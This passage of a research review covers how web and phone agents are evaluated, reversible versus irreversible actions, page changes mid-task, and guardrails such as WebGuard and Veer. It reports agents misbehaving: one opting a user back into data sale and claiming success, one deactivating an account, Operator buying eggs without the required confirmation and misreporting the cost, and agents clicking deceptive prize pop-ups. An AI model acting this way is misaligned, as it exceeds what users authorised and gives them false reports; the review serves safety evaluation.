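An experiment by Yang and colleagues shows how a snapshot test can miss the effect of a design decision. They trained a version of their smallest agent to act without first writing out its reasoning. Its score on the web recordings rose slightly, from 42.7% to 43.4%. On recordings of phone tasks, it fell from 55.8% to 48.7%. On AndroidWorld, a closed-loop test in which the agent operates phone apps, its success rate more than halved, from 25.2% to 12.2%. A developer with only the web recordings would have concluded that the written reasoning was unnecessary.

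The training method also affected how well recordings predicted closed-loop success. Yang and colleagues compared phone-task scores for many intermediate versions of their agents. The correlation between recorded and closed-loop scores was 0.89 for versions trained with a penalty for drifting away from an earlier version that imitated human demonstrations, and 0.63 for versions trained without it. This fits the theory, because an agent that behaves like the people in the recordings mostly visits the pages they visited. A developer who has found a strong correlation for one family of agents therefore can't assume it will hold for the next.

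*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* reports similar results for six models that operate phones. Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking had the lowest score on recordings, matching 54.5% of the recorded steps, but completed 52.0% of AndroidWorld tasks. Qwen2.5-VL-3B matched slightly more steps, 56.7%, but completed only 13.0% of the tasks. Scores on recordings accounted for 48% of the variation in closed-loop success. This share rose to 62% when the test gave each model its own earlier reasoning as history wherever its action had matched the recording. With only six models, that increase could easily be due to chance.

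The most likely explanation for these gaps is that agents can explore and correct themselves in a closed-loop test, while any failed step on a recording fails the whole task. *UItron (2025)*, which introduces another agent for phones and computers, makes this argument. All of these studies measured success, though, and none measured harm. An agent that keeps trying after a mistake completes more tasks, but it also takes more actions on pages that no evaluator has looked at.

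### A precedent from self-driving cars

Self-driving car researchers ran into this problem several years earlier. They can test a driving model in an open loop, by comparing its decisions with a human driver's on recorded footage, or in a closed loop, by letting it drive in a simulator.

For *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 models to steer a simulated car. They measured each model's steering error on recorded drives and its success rate on trips through an unfamiliar town. The correlation between mean squared error, the usual error measure, and success rate had a magnitude of only 0.39. This may somewhat understate the relationship, because they excluded the half of the models that scored worst on the recorded drives.

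Two of the models had similar average steering errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. A large but brief error hardly affects an average over hours of driving. Codevilla and colleagues also point out that small random errors make a car wobble around the right course, while a consistent pull to one side eventually causes a crash. A web agent makes the first kind of error when it sometimes clicks the wrong link, and the second kind when it accepts every optional extra.

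The correlation rose to 0.77 when Codevilla and colleagues added recordings from two cameras pointed 30 degrees left and right. These showed roughly what a car would see after drifting off course, so the test now covered whether the model would steer back. Web evaluators could do something similar by saving the checkout page with the seat charge still included, or with a return ticket in the basket, and checking whether the agent corrects the mistake. This would make snapshot tests more informative about recovery and no harder to repeat.

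In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found that open-loop and closed-loop scores could even move in opposite directions. They used a simulator called nuPlan to test planners, the part of a self-driving system that chooses the car's route over the next few seconds. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and the closed-loop scores here come from tests in which the other cars react.

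| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open, which learned from human driving | 86 | 54 |
| IDM, a simple set of driving rules | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed, which simulates several rule-based plans and picks the best | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid, which is PDM-Closed with learned long-range adjustments | 84 | 92 |

In one scenario, IDM got a low open-loop score because it chose a different lane from the human driver, though the choice was acceptable and it stayed safely on the road. PDM-Open chose the same lane as the human, but its small errors accumulated in the closed loop until it left the road.

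PDM-Hybrid's scores are perhaps the most worrying for anyone who relies on open-loop tests. PDM-Hybrid changes only the part of PDM-Closed's plan more than two seconds ahead, which the simulator's steering controller doesn't use. The change doubled the open-loop score without improving the driving.

*Towards learning-based planning (2024)*, which describes the nuPlan benchmark, warns that the other cars in the reactive test follow rules similar to IDM's, which may give IDM an unfair advantage. But IDM also beat PDM-Open by 76 to 50 in Dauner and colleagues' version where the other cars replayed their recorded movements, so the similarity in rules can't explain the whole gap.

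In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) used longer routes, more towns and more measures of failure than Codevilla and colleagues, and found even weaker correlations. They improved the correlation by more than 13% when they gave extra weight to errors the model made when it was uncertain. To measure uncertainty, they ran the model several times with random parts of the network switched off and checked how much its outputs varied.

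Web agents probably have an advantage over self-driving cars, because a car has to keep steering, whereas a web agent can usually stop, reread the page and go back. Open-loop tests overrated the learned driving planners, but in Zheng and colleagues' experiment such tests underrated the best web agents. The driving results are a good reason to distrust rankings based on recorded paths, but they don't show whether a particular web agent's score is too high or too low.

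### Violations that no single action reveals

Harm can also build up from steps that each look acceptable. Clicking "Pay now" is the right action only if the agent has removed the seat charge, and an evaluator who looks at the click alone can't tell whether it has.

*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) tests for this kind of risk in office work. Its core set has 124 traces, each recording an agent's earlier steps and the final action it is about to take. In 100 of them, the final action looks routine and breaks company policy only because of what came before. The other 24 are controls in which the violation is clear from the action itself. Each of the 100 is also paired with a harmless trace that has the same final action but a different history, so a detector can't do well just by flagging that action every time.

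The 100 traces use four mechanisms, with 25 traces for each. The last two columns show how many violations GPT-4o-mini detected.

| Mechanism | Example | From the action alone | From the reconstructed state |
|---|---|---|---|
| State accumulation | A form for an outside partner combines customers' identities with their purchase histories | 2 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Destination dependence | An order notification is about to go to someone other than the customer | 3 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
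| Authorisation dependence | A product update is ready to publish, but nobody has given the required approval | 1 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| Goal-shift dependence | The user asked for new banner text, but the agent has changed a different shop setting | 3 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

With only the final action and the policies, the model detected 9% of the violations. In the second test, it also received the user's request, the earlier steps and background records such as approvals and data-sensitivity labels, and had to work out the relevant facts from these before judging the action. It detected 96% of the violations and correctly cleared 94% of the harmless twins. Four other models detected 7% to 13% of the violations without this added information and 88% to 97% with it. On the 24 controls, GPT-4o-mini detected every violation both with and without the added information.

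A detector given the history may still miss state-dependent violations. Cong and colleagues tested a set of rules that checked the earlier steps without working out the resulting state, and it failed to stop 92% of these violations. GuardAgent, a stronger safeguard that uses a language model to reason about the steps, still failed to stop 39%.

The gap between 9% and 96% comes partly from the study's design. Cong and colleagues wrote the traces so that the final action would look harmless, and they acknowledge that their results can't show how common such violations are in practice. The detector that did well also had the approval records and sensitivity labels, so the improvement didn't come only from seeing the agent's earlier steps.

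They also audited four weeks of records from a company's marketing agent. The agent completed 92% of its tasks, and only 8% of outcomes broke policy. But the audit found that 61% of risky workflows still ended in a policy violation, a measure the benchmark calls residual risk. The audit counted actions the agent had proposed but whose harm had not yet happened, such as sending out a campaign draft that contained internal prices. They confirmed each violation by replaying the action in a sandbox.

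A frozen trace can therefore expose accumulated risk if the evaluator saves the account records along with the pages and scores the whole history. Few existing test items require this. Cong and colleagues counted only 30 of 3,057 risky items in ST-WebAgentBench, a safety benchmark for web agents, in which the violation depends on reconstructed state. They counted none among the 21 risky items in WASP, which tests agents against prompt injection.

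Researchers can write traces to test whether a detector recognises a dangerous state, but those traces can't show how often an agent gets into one. To measure that, an evaluator has to run the agent in a closed loop, save everything it does and then score the saved history.

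## Pages and accounts that change during a task

An agent can choose correctly at every step and still do the wrong thing, because a live website can change while the agent is deciding. Suppose the agent buying the ticket from York to Edinburgh has removed the seat charge and sees a total of £54. While it works out what to do next, another customer takes the last seat at that fare and the total rises to £66. The agent then clicks "Pay now" and breaks the user's £60 limit, although the click was right for the page it had read. On a saved page, the total would have stayed at £54 however long the agent took.

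### The gap between reading and clicking

Security researchers call this problem *time of check to time of use*. In the classic case, a program checks that a user may open a file and then opens it by name. If someone has swapped the file in the meantime, the program opens something it never checked. Operating systems can often prevent this by combining the check and the use in one operation. A web agent can't do the same, because browsers give outside programs no general way to pause a page while they decide what to do.

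An agent may act on a screenshot that is several seconds old. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks. The time from screenshot to action averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. People also take time to act, but they usually keep looking at the screen while they decide.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, give a condition for when this gap is a problem. Let s_c be the web state when the agent reads the page and s_u the state when its action takes effect. Let Bind(a, s) be the element or value that action a refers to in state s. The agent is vulnerable if

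s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

The second half of the condition rules out harmless changes. If a news ticker updates while the agent is thinking, the state has changed, but clicking "Pay now" still makes the same payment. When the fare rises, the button looks the same and hasn't moved, but clicking it now pays £66.

An agent may also check information several steps before using it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) examines agents that call software tools and finds that in 56 of 66 tasks, something the agent has read could change before a later step relies on it. The rail agent has the same problem if it chooses a train from the list and pays several pages later.

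### Layout, data and expiring state

Jiang and colleagues divide the changes into three types. They all happen within seconds, unlike the redesigns that make snapshots outdated over months.

Layout changes alter which elements are on the page or where they are. On the Forbes homepage, for example, an advert loads after the article links and can cover the spot where the agent was about to click. The harm depends on what the click hits instead. Opening an advert wastes a few seconds, while accepting a subscription could cost money.

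Data changes alter a price, a stock level or a balance without changing the layout. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, the user wants a plane ticket only if it costs at most $600. The page shows $500 when the agent reads it and $700 by the time the agent clicks. The next page doesn't show the new price, so an agent that misses the change can't notice it later.

One-time login codes and timed CAPTCHAs can expire during a task. An agent that responds too late usually just fails, because the site rejects the old code and asks for another. But if the agent always takes longer than the code lasts, it may keep trying until the site locks the user out.

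### Ten agents on DynWeb

To test agents on these changes, Jiang and colleagues built a benchmark called DynWeb. It has nine pages that change on a fixed schedule and five cases on real websites, including rotating promotions on Amazon and live share prices on Yahoo Finance. Each case has a rule for deciding whether the agent acted on outdated information.

All ten open-source agents tested failed every case involving data or expiring state, and seven also failed every layout case. The three that passed the layout cases choose a button by its identity in the page's code. If the button moves, the click still lands on it, and if the button disappears, the click usually fails. The other seven click at screen coordinates. One of them, Midscene, also reads the page's code but did no better than agents that see only screenshots, so for layout changes, how an agent clicks mattered more than how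 it reads the page.

These results show that the agents don't notice changes, but not how often the problem would occur in real use, because the changes were timed to fall within the gap. The scoring was also strict, since an agent that reported a share price from a few seconds earlier counted as failing. To estimate how often an agent would pay the wrong fare, an evaluator would need to know how often fares change. The chance of a change during a 6.5-second gap is about 1 in 550 if a fare changes once an hour on average, and about 1 in 10 if it changes once a minute, as it might during a sale.

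Outdated information seems to cause some failures. In *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026), 26.3% of the failures examined involved on-screen evidence that didn't exist, was stale or didn't belong to the live target. That category covers much more than changes during a task, so the share due to timing alone must be lower.

### Checking again before acting

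Jiang and colleagues' defence checks the page again just before each action. When the agent reads the page, the browser starts recording changes to its text, structure and layout. Once the agent has chosen an action, the harness checks this record and, if anything relevant has changed, cancels the action and alerts the user.

They added the check to one of the agents that had failed every case and ran each case ten times, counting a case as failed if any of its ten runs failed. The agent failed all 14 cases without the check and none with it. Adding a warning about page updates to the agent's instructions made no measurable difference. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step, compared with the 5 to 15 seconds a model typically spends reasoning.

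A gap of about 0.13 seconds remains between the check and the action. In two stress tests of 1,000 trials each, the page changed undetected during this gap twice in one test and three times in the other.

The bigger problem is probably unnecessary interruptions. The check ignores cosmetic changes but can stop the agent when an advert refreshes. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they don't report how often it happens or how many tasks the agent still completes. If harmless changes interrupted just 2% of steps, 55% of 40-step tasks would have at least one interruption, and users might start approving alerts without reading them. The result should be reported alongside the number of tasks completed, because an agent that stopped at every step would also have failed none of the 14 cases.

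The check also covers only changes that reach the browser. If a seat has sold out on the rail company's server but the page hasn't updated, the record is empty and the agent goes ahead. Recording restarts each time the agent reads a page, so the check wouldn't flag a fare that had risen between the list of trains and the checkout, and the agent would have to notice the difference itself. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could let an agent attach a condition to an action, such as that the button and its details haven't changed, and carry out the action only if the condition still holds.

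Xu tested a similar defence that compares screenshots and the list of open windows. It caught all 180 changes involving a new window or overlay, each in under 0.1 seconds, but almost none of the changes that left no visible trace, such as a hidden option that alters what a click does.

### What to do after a change

In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) compared three ways for the harness to respond after it detects a change: keeping the original action, running the model again on the new page, and updating only the click position or typed text. The table shows successes out of 100 trials with Qwen3.8-27B, an open model.

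| Change while the model is reasoning | Keep the action | Run the model again | Update the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site replaces a login code after 2 seconds | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| Banner moves a button after 2 seconds | 0 | Not reported | 100 |
| Target drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Target drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Running the model again worked when the page changed only once. When the target kept moving, the extra seconds of reasoning made the new action outdated too. Updating took about a millisecond, but Chen and Wang had to write a separate update method for each kind of task.

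An automatic update is also the wrong response to some changes. If a button has moved, the harness can safely move the click, but if the fare has risen to £66, updating the price and clicking would break the user's limit. Chen and Wang had a comparable task in which a trading signal reversed. Updating the details of the action couldn't fix the problem, because the agent needed to make a different decision.

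A more general approach is to have a second model monitor the screen. In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that can interrupt the agent's reasoning or cancel its next action when the page changes. They tested it on 49 web tasks from DynaCU-Bench (*Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use*, 2026), a benchmark that includes dashboards that update while the agent is viewing them. The agent's success rate rose modestly, from 39.5% to 44.2%.

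### Network failures and broken pages

Pages also sometimes fail to load, servers return errors, and buttons appear before the code behind them is ready. Snapshots and replicas normally leave these faults out. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) describes a tool that adds them to existing benchmarks. The tool intercepts traffic between the agent and the website, delaying some responses and replacing others with error pages or pop-ups, so evaluators don't have to change the agent or the benchmark.

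The table shows the share of tasks that agents running on GPT-4o completed on two sets of replica sites, WebArena and REAL, and on WebVoyager's live sites.

| Benchmark | No added fault | Network error | Server error |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 4.5% | 7.1% |
| WebVoyager | 42.0% | 2.0% | 30.0% |

GPT-4o is an old model and current agents probably recover more often, so the way the agents failed is more useful to know than the size of these drops. On WebArena, a network error cut the average run from 12.6 steps to 3.2, because agents often declared the task impossible and stopped. The WebVoyager agent coped better with server errors because its designers had programmed it to return to Google after one.

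Telling agents to refresh the page after an error raised success on WebArena from 3.7% to 7.1% for network errors and from 5.3% to 9.0% for server errors. On REAL, the instruction didn't help with network errors. Slow-loading scripts had little effect on WebVoyager's live sites but did more harm on the replicas, which load fewer scripts and so depend more on each one. The same fault may therefore do more harm on a replica than on a commercial site.

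In most of these failures, the agent didn't complete the task but did nothing unsafe. Giving up halfway can do harm, though, for example if the agent has cancelled an old booking and can't reach the page to make a new one.

The clearly unsafe result came from a static attack, a deceptive pop-up offering a prize. Kara and colleagues showed it to three models on REAL's 112 tasks, and the models clicked to accept the prize in 87% to 98% of tasks. The click took them to an unrelated website, where some agents noticed and tried to leave. Others carried on with the task, and one searched the fake site for a laptop. An agent that carried on like this while booking a ticket might give the user's personal details to a stranger.

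WAREX doesn't cover connections that fail after a payment goes through but before the confirmation arrives. An agent buying a train ticket would then see the same error page as if the rail company had never taken the payment. If it pays again, the user may end up with two non-refundable tickets. The advice to refresh and retry is sensible for a page that won't load but risky here, so the agent should first check the user's bookings or email.

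Other fault tests cover parts of this problem. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) classifies faults by whether a retry can succeed, but a retry can succeed and still be harmful if the first attempt also went through. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) introduces faults into agents' tool actions and checks the effects on a test database, where a duplicate order would appear. Because it sets the model's proposed actions before the faults occur, it can test whether the surrounding software prevents duplicates, but not whether a model that sees an error would decide to pay again.

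### Settings that are already correct

The right action also depends on the state of the user's account before the task starts. If a user asks an agent to turn off marketing emails that are already off, the agent should check the setting and leave it unchanged.

*WebSP-Eval* (Ramesh, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 138 security and privacy tasks across 28 live websites, such as rejecting cookies, signing out old sessions and making a profile private. Sixty-two of the tasks are run from two starting states, one with the relevant settings on and one with them off, which brings the total to 200.

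On a live site, one agent's changes would remain when the next agent started. Ramesh and colleagues therefore recorded a person setting up each task and wrote a script that repeats those clicks before every run. The script reads the current setting, clicks only if it needs changing, and checks the result. For tasks about old sessions, they opened five sessions in advance. This setup lets an evaluator give every agent the same starting point without creating a new account each time.

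The method leaves out banking sites and sites that require two-factor authentication, where mistakes could be especially serious. A website update can also break the script, as happened when the games shop Steam renamed its cookie settings during the study. Recording the steps again takes about two minutes.

Without directions to the right page, Gemini 3 Pro completed 82.5% of the 200 tasks, the best result of the eight models. Comparing the two starting states showed that models tended to act when no action was needed. Most of the 62 tasks involved turning something off, so an agent usually had to click if the setting was on and leave it alone if it was off. With directions, seven of the eight models did better from "on". Across all eight, there were 108 cases where a model succeeded only from "on" and 58 where it succeeded only from "off". Without directions, five models did better from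 "on", and the totals were closer, at 94 and 69. Some tasks involved turning settings both on and off, so these figures are only a rough measure of needless clicking.

A needless click can leave the user worse off than if the agent had done nothing. In one task, the user asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to opt out of the sale of personal data. The account was already opted out, but the label was confusing. The agent clicked the switch, which opted the user back in, and reported success. Ramesh and colleagues reviewed 288 failures by hand and found 76 in which the model misread a setting and wrongly treated the task as successful.

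The screen can also differ from what the website has saved. On Steam, Gemini 3 Pro unticked the right email options but never scrolled down to "Save Changes", so the account didn't change. In a more drastic failure, Gemini 2.5 Flash deactivated the user's Pinterest account when it couldn't find the sign-out button.

Recordings of people at work are likely to miss the cases where the agent should do nothing. Someone recording the task "turn off marketing emails" will normally start with them on, since otherwise there is nothing to record. An agent that always clicks the switch would therefore get full marks.

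### Changes that a script can reproduce

Evaluators could add many of these changes to saved pages, but showing the agent changing screenshots isn't enough. Chen and Wang ran the same tasks in three versions. In the Paused version, the page stays the same until the agent acts. In Replay, the agent sees the page change on schedule, but the test still accepts an action that was right for the original page. In Live, the action has to be right for the page as it is when the action arrives.

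When it had to click a notification, Qwen3.8-27B succeeded every time in Paused and Replay but never in Live, because it took 5.3 seconds to act and the notification disappeared after 4. Its success rate also fell from 100% to 0% on the tasks with a moving target and a reversing trading signal, even though its actions arrived before the deadline. Another agent's success rate fell from 96% in Replay to 29% in Live. A scripted snapshot therefore needs to score each action against the page's state when the action arrives.

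| Change | What a saved page would need |
|---|---|
| Button moves | A timed layout change and a record of what the click hits |
| Fare passes the user's limit | A timed price change, scored against the price at the click |
| Login code expires | A timer and a rule that rejects old codes |
| Page fails to load | An error page that goes away after a refresh |
| Setting is already correct | A second copy of the page, with no change as the right answer |
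| Confirmation gets lost after payment | A working order record that shows whether the agent paid twice |

The last of these is close to a simulated test, since the saved page now needs a small server behind it.

The evaluator also has to decide when each change happens. If the fare rises eight seconds after the page loads, an agent that responds in four seconds never encounters the change. Fixed timing is a fair test of the whole product, because faster agents face less of this risk on real sites too. To test whether an agent notices changes, the evaluator should instead raise the fare after the agent has read the page and before it clicks, so that every agent encounters the change.

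## Purchases, deletions and other actions that cannot be undone

If an agent pays £66 for a train ticket when the user's limit was £60, the harm depends on whether the user can get the money back. A saved page can show the price rising before the agent clicks, but the click doesn't buy a real ticket, so the evaluator can't find out what it would take to undo the purchase.

### What the user can restore, and when

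An agent's action is reversible for as long as the user can get back to an equally good position without spending more money or effort than they would accept. How long that is depends on the action and on the state of the website when the agent takes it.

After unticking the seat charge on the rail checkout, the agent can reverse the change with one click until it pays. A flexible ticket might cost £10 to cancel at any time before departure, but once the payment goes through, cancelling the non-refundable ticket loses the full £54. If an email program waits 30 seconds before sending, the user can stop a mistaken message only within those 30 seconds. Time limits like this matter more when an agent is acting, because a user who isn't watching may not hear about the action until the limit has passed.

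K also depends on things the page doesn't show. Deleting a photo album is a small mistake if the company keeps a copy for a month and a serious one if it doesn't. For payments, K depends partly on banks and the law. A bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the legal protections as murky. Google's payment protocol records what information each party to a purchase received, but Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) warns that this record doesn't help when an agent buys something the user didn't approve.

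Agent software rarely makes up for this. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. It finds that researchers have concentrated more on storing and retrieving that information than on recovering from mistakes, and it calls rollback the rarest capability.

### Two ways to classify actions

*WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) sorts actions into three levels by their consequences. SAFE actions have trivial effects that the user can undo immediately, such as typing a review without submitting it. LOW actions have minor, reversible effects on the user alone, such as logging out or adding an item to a basket. HIGH actions, such as sending an email or deleting an account, have significant or irreversible effects and may affect other people or carry legal, financial or ethical risks.

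Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025) classify actions for a different purpose in *WebOperator*. Their agent explores several routes through a website and returns to an earlier page when a route looks unpromising, so it has to know which actions would prevent it from returning. They call an action safe if it changes only temporary state, such as the scroll position or an open menu, and destructive if it changes persistent state, which includes cookies and the company's server records. After a destructive action, the agent discards all the earlier pages it had planned to revisit and restarts its search from the current one.

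Applying both sets of definitions to the rail checkout gives these results:

| Action | WebGuard level | WebOperator class |
|---|---|---|
| Untick the seat charge | SAFE | Safe, unless the site saves the choice on its server |
| Add the ticket to the basket | LOW | Destructive, if the server stores the basket |
| Click "Checkout" to see the payment page | SAFE | Safe, if it only loads a page |
| Log out | LOW | Destructive |
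| Click "Pay now" | HIGH | Destructive |

WebOperator's definition puts logging out in the same class as buying a non-refundable ticket. That makes sense for an agent that needs to retrace its steps, but counting destructive actions would be a poor way to measure harm. WebGuard's levels are closer to what a user cares about, although HIGH still combines how large an action's effect is with whether it can be undone. A £2,000 hotel booking with free cancellation and a £5 payment with no refund could both be HIGH.

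WebOperator's agent checks for destructive actions twice. Before acting, it treats most button clicks and presses of the Enter key as possibly destructive, with exceptions for labels such as "back" and "search". After acting, it looks at the type of request the browser sent. A GET request normally just fetches information, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests usually change something on the server. On WebArena's replica sites, the second check confirmed only about 37% of the actions the first had flagged.

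The second check is more accurate, but it comes too late to prevent a payment. It can also flag harmless actions, since some sites use POST requests for ordinary searches. An evaluator can't run it on a normal snapshot, because clicking a button there sends nothing to the company's server. A recording that includes network traffic would show the request type only for the button the person clicked.

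### Predicting what a button will do

WebGuard contains 4,939 actions from 193 real websites. It is meant for training and testing guardrails, models that check each action an agent proposes and refer the risky ones to the user.

Trained annotators spent up to an hour on each site looking for actions that would change something. They first completed any steps an action required, such as filling in a form before recording its submit button. They then gave the action a risk level while a browser extension saved the page. To avoid doing harm, they carried out an action only if they couldn't otherwise tell how risky it was, and they could change the label after seeing the result. Once they had labelled every such state-changing action on a page, the rest defaulted to SAFE. Three reviewers then checked the labels and the saved pages.

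In the test, a model sees the saved page and one proposed action, then predicts the action's level. Zheng and colleagues held back four sets of actions from training: those from rarely visited websites, from two categories of site absent from the training data (social and entertainment), from new websites in familiar categories, and from websites in the training data. The table shows the share of HIGH actions that each model labelled HIGH when working from screenshots.

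| Model | Rarely visited sites | New categories | New sites | Familiar sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.0% | 39.0% | 47.5% | 42.0% |
| o3 | 31.2% | 38.7% | 50.8% | 41.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.0% | 38.1% | 51.2% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.0% | 66.3% | 79.5% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0% | 22.3% | 21.1% | 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned on WebGuard | 86.0% | 66.8% | 90.2% | 83.2% |

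GPT-4o-mini looks better than the larger models here, but it recognised only 6.5% to 22.0% of LOW actions, probably because it labelled many of them HIGH. A guardrail that did this would interrupt the user constantly. With extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet caught the same share of HIGH actions in new categories as it did without it, and a smaller share in the other three sets.

Fine-tuning raised the small Qwen model's overall accuracy from 37% to 80% and the share of HIGH actions it caught from 20% to 76%, but it still missed 33% of HIGH actions in new categories. If a weekend trip involves three HIGH actions in a new category, and the misses are independent, there is a 70% chance that at least one passes the guardrail without an alert. A miss can do harm only if the agent is doing the wrong thing, because the user then loses the chance to stop it.

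All of these models are old, and current ones may do much better. The mistakes still show some of what makes the task hard. The fine-tuned guardrail sometimes judged a button by its label, for example rating a "Checkout" button HIGH when it only opened the next page. It also tended to rate harmless steps in serious tasks too high, such as ticking a box to acknowledge the terms of a passport application.

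This is probably the best safety use of snapshots, because it avoids the problems with scoring recorded paths. Each item is one page and one action, and each action has its own label.

A model's ability to predict that a button is risky doesn't show whether an agent would click it, just as flagging an injection doesn't show that a model would ignore it. To estimate the rate of harm, an evaluator would need to know how often the agent proposes each HIGH action and how often the guardrail misses it.

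Annotators also avoided carrying out risky actions, so many HIGH labels are based on a person's reading of the page rather than on what the server did. Most of these labels are probably right, because people have a good idea of what "Delete account" means. They are less reliable about details that can decide whether an action is reversible, such as whether the company allows 30 days to cancel a deletion.

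### The same click with a different effect

WebGuard's instructions are for the model to judge the proposed action without considering the risk of the overall task. Clicking "Pay now" is therefore rated HIGH whether the basket contains only the ticket the user wanted or also insurance that the site added without being asked. A guardrail that shows the same "Allow this payment?" prompt in both cases does little to help the user notice the insurance.

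In *Before Acting, Change the State*, Yang, Cheng and Xie (2026) give the example of a shop that automatically adds a warranty to the basket. The agent has to click the checkout button to buy the product, but that click now also buys the warranty. An action is authorised only if the user's request allows every effect the action has in the current web state. Preselected options, saved settings and consent given on an earlier page can all add effects without changing how the button looks.

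Their defence, Veer, changes the web state before the agent continues. It first uses the original request to list what the user has authorised, and nothing on a website can add to that list. Before each action, a model predicts the effects and compares them with the list. If the action would do something unauthorised, Veer identifies the setting responsible, plans all the clicks needed to correct it, and checks the page after each one. In one test, a user asked for the date of their last flu shot, and the agent was about to agree to broad sharing of health data. Veer removed the consent, and the agent found the date.

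Yang and colleagues tested Veer on 471 combinations of tasks and deceptive designs from two existing benchmarks, TrickyArena and WebDecept. The table shows results for an agent running on GPT-5.6-Luna in the 88 TrickyArena cases with a single deceptive design. SafePred and DUDE-S2 are rival defences that review the agent's proposed actions.

| Defence | Task completed | Deceptive design succeeded | Task completed safely |
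|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7% | 29.5% | 60.2% |
| DUDE-S2 | 86.4% | 34.1% | 56.8% |
| SafePred | 86.4% | 28.4% | 63.6% |
| Veer, blocking actions instead of correcting the state | 51.1% | 11.4% | 50.0% |
| Veer | 86.4% | 4.5% | 85.2% |

Blocking made the agent safer mainly by stopping it from finishing the task. Correcting the state let it continue, which suggests that in most of these cases the agent had chosen a reasonable action in the wrong state.

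The clearest result for purchases comes from a WebDecept scenario that adds a donation to the shopping basket. The unprotected agent paid for it in 37 of 45 tasks, and the agent with Veer never did. When several deceptive designs appeared together in TrickyArena, at least one succeeded in 14.7% of cases with Veer, compared with 54.4% without it. The agent completed fewer WebDecept tasks overall with Veer (41.0%) than without it (47.6%), partly because two of the seven scenarios had no defined safe way to finish.

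Veer can act only on what the browser shows. If no page mentions that a subscription will renew at a higher price, Veer cannot detect or correct the problem. The benchmarks use controlled sites with known tricks, so the results don't show how often the defence would help, or interrupt needlessly, on ordinary shopping sites.

Evaluators could test part of this with snapshots by saving a checkout with and without the warranty, much as Cong and colleagues paired risky traces with harmless ones. That wouldn't show whether the agent could remove the warranty and then buy the right product. The record of earlier pages also matters here, since Veer's rate of safe completion fell from 85.2% to 77.3% without it.

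### How an average hides a rare loss

DUDE-S2, SafePred and Veer all completed 86.4% of the TrickyArena tasks, so a developer comparing only task success would have seen no difference between them. The rate of deceptive outcomes is more useful, but it treats every outcome as equally bad. Of the unprotected agent's 26 deceptive outcomes, four involved cookie choices and only one was an unwanted warranty. A defence that prevented only the four cookie choices would look four times as effective as one that prevented only the warranty, even though the warranty might cost the user far more.

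Expected loss takes severity into account. If outcome i has probability p_i and costs the user L_i, then

Expected loss = Σ p_i × L_i

Suppose two agents each attempt 1,000 train bookings and both succeed 95% of the time. When Agent A fails, it always gives up, which wastes about £1 of the user's time. Agent B usually does the same, but twice it buys a non-refundable first-class ticket for £600.

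| Outcome | Loss each time | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the right ticket | £0 | 950 | 950 |
| Gives up | £1 | 50 | 48 |
| Buys the £600 ticket | £600 | 0 | 2 |
| Average loss per booking | | £0.05 | £1.25 |

Agents A and B have the same success rate, but B costs its users 25 times as much. If users could cancel the expensive ticket for £10, B's average loss would fall to about £0.07. B's behaviour would be the same, and almost all of the improvement would come from the refund policy.

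A short test would probably not reveal the difference. With two such purchases per 1,000 bookings, a test of 100 bookings has an 82% chance of including none. An evaluator would need about 1,500 bookings for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Evaluators can look for these errors more efficiently by using snapshots to test the agent many times on the pages where an expensive mistake is possible. They still need a closed-loop test to learn how often the agent reaches those pages.

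### Two agents that acted without asking

In February 2025, columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He recounts in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025) that he had logged the agent in to his grocery accounts, which held his saved card details, and then walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his card app alerted him to a purchase on Instacart, and the eggs were later delivered to his door. Operator had ordered them for $13.19, and a tip, delivery and other fees brought the total to $31.43. It reported the total as $19.68, probably because the checkout screen obscured some of the fees.

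OpenAI designed Operator to ask for confirmation before any significant or irreversible action, including purchases. The company acknowledged that the agent had made a mistake and said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". ChatGPT's later agent mode has the same rule for purchases and emails, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people.

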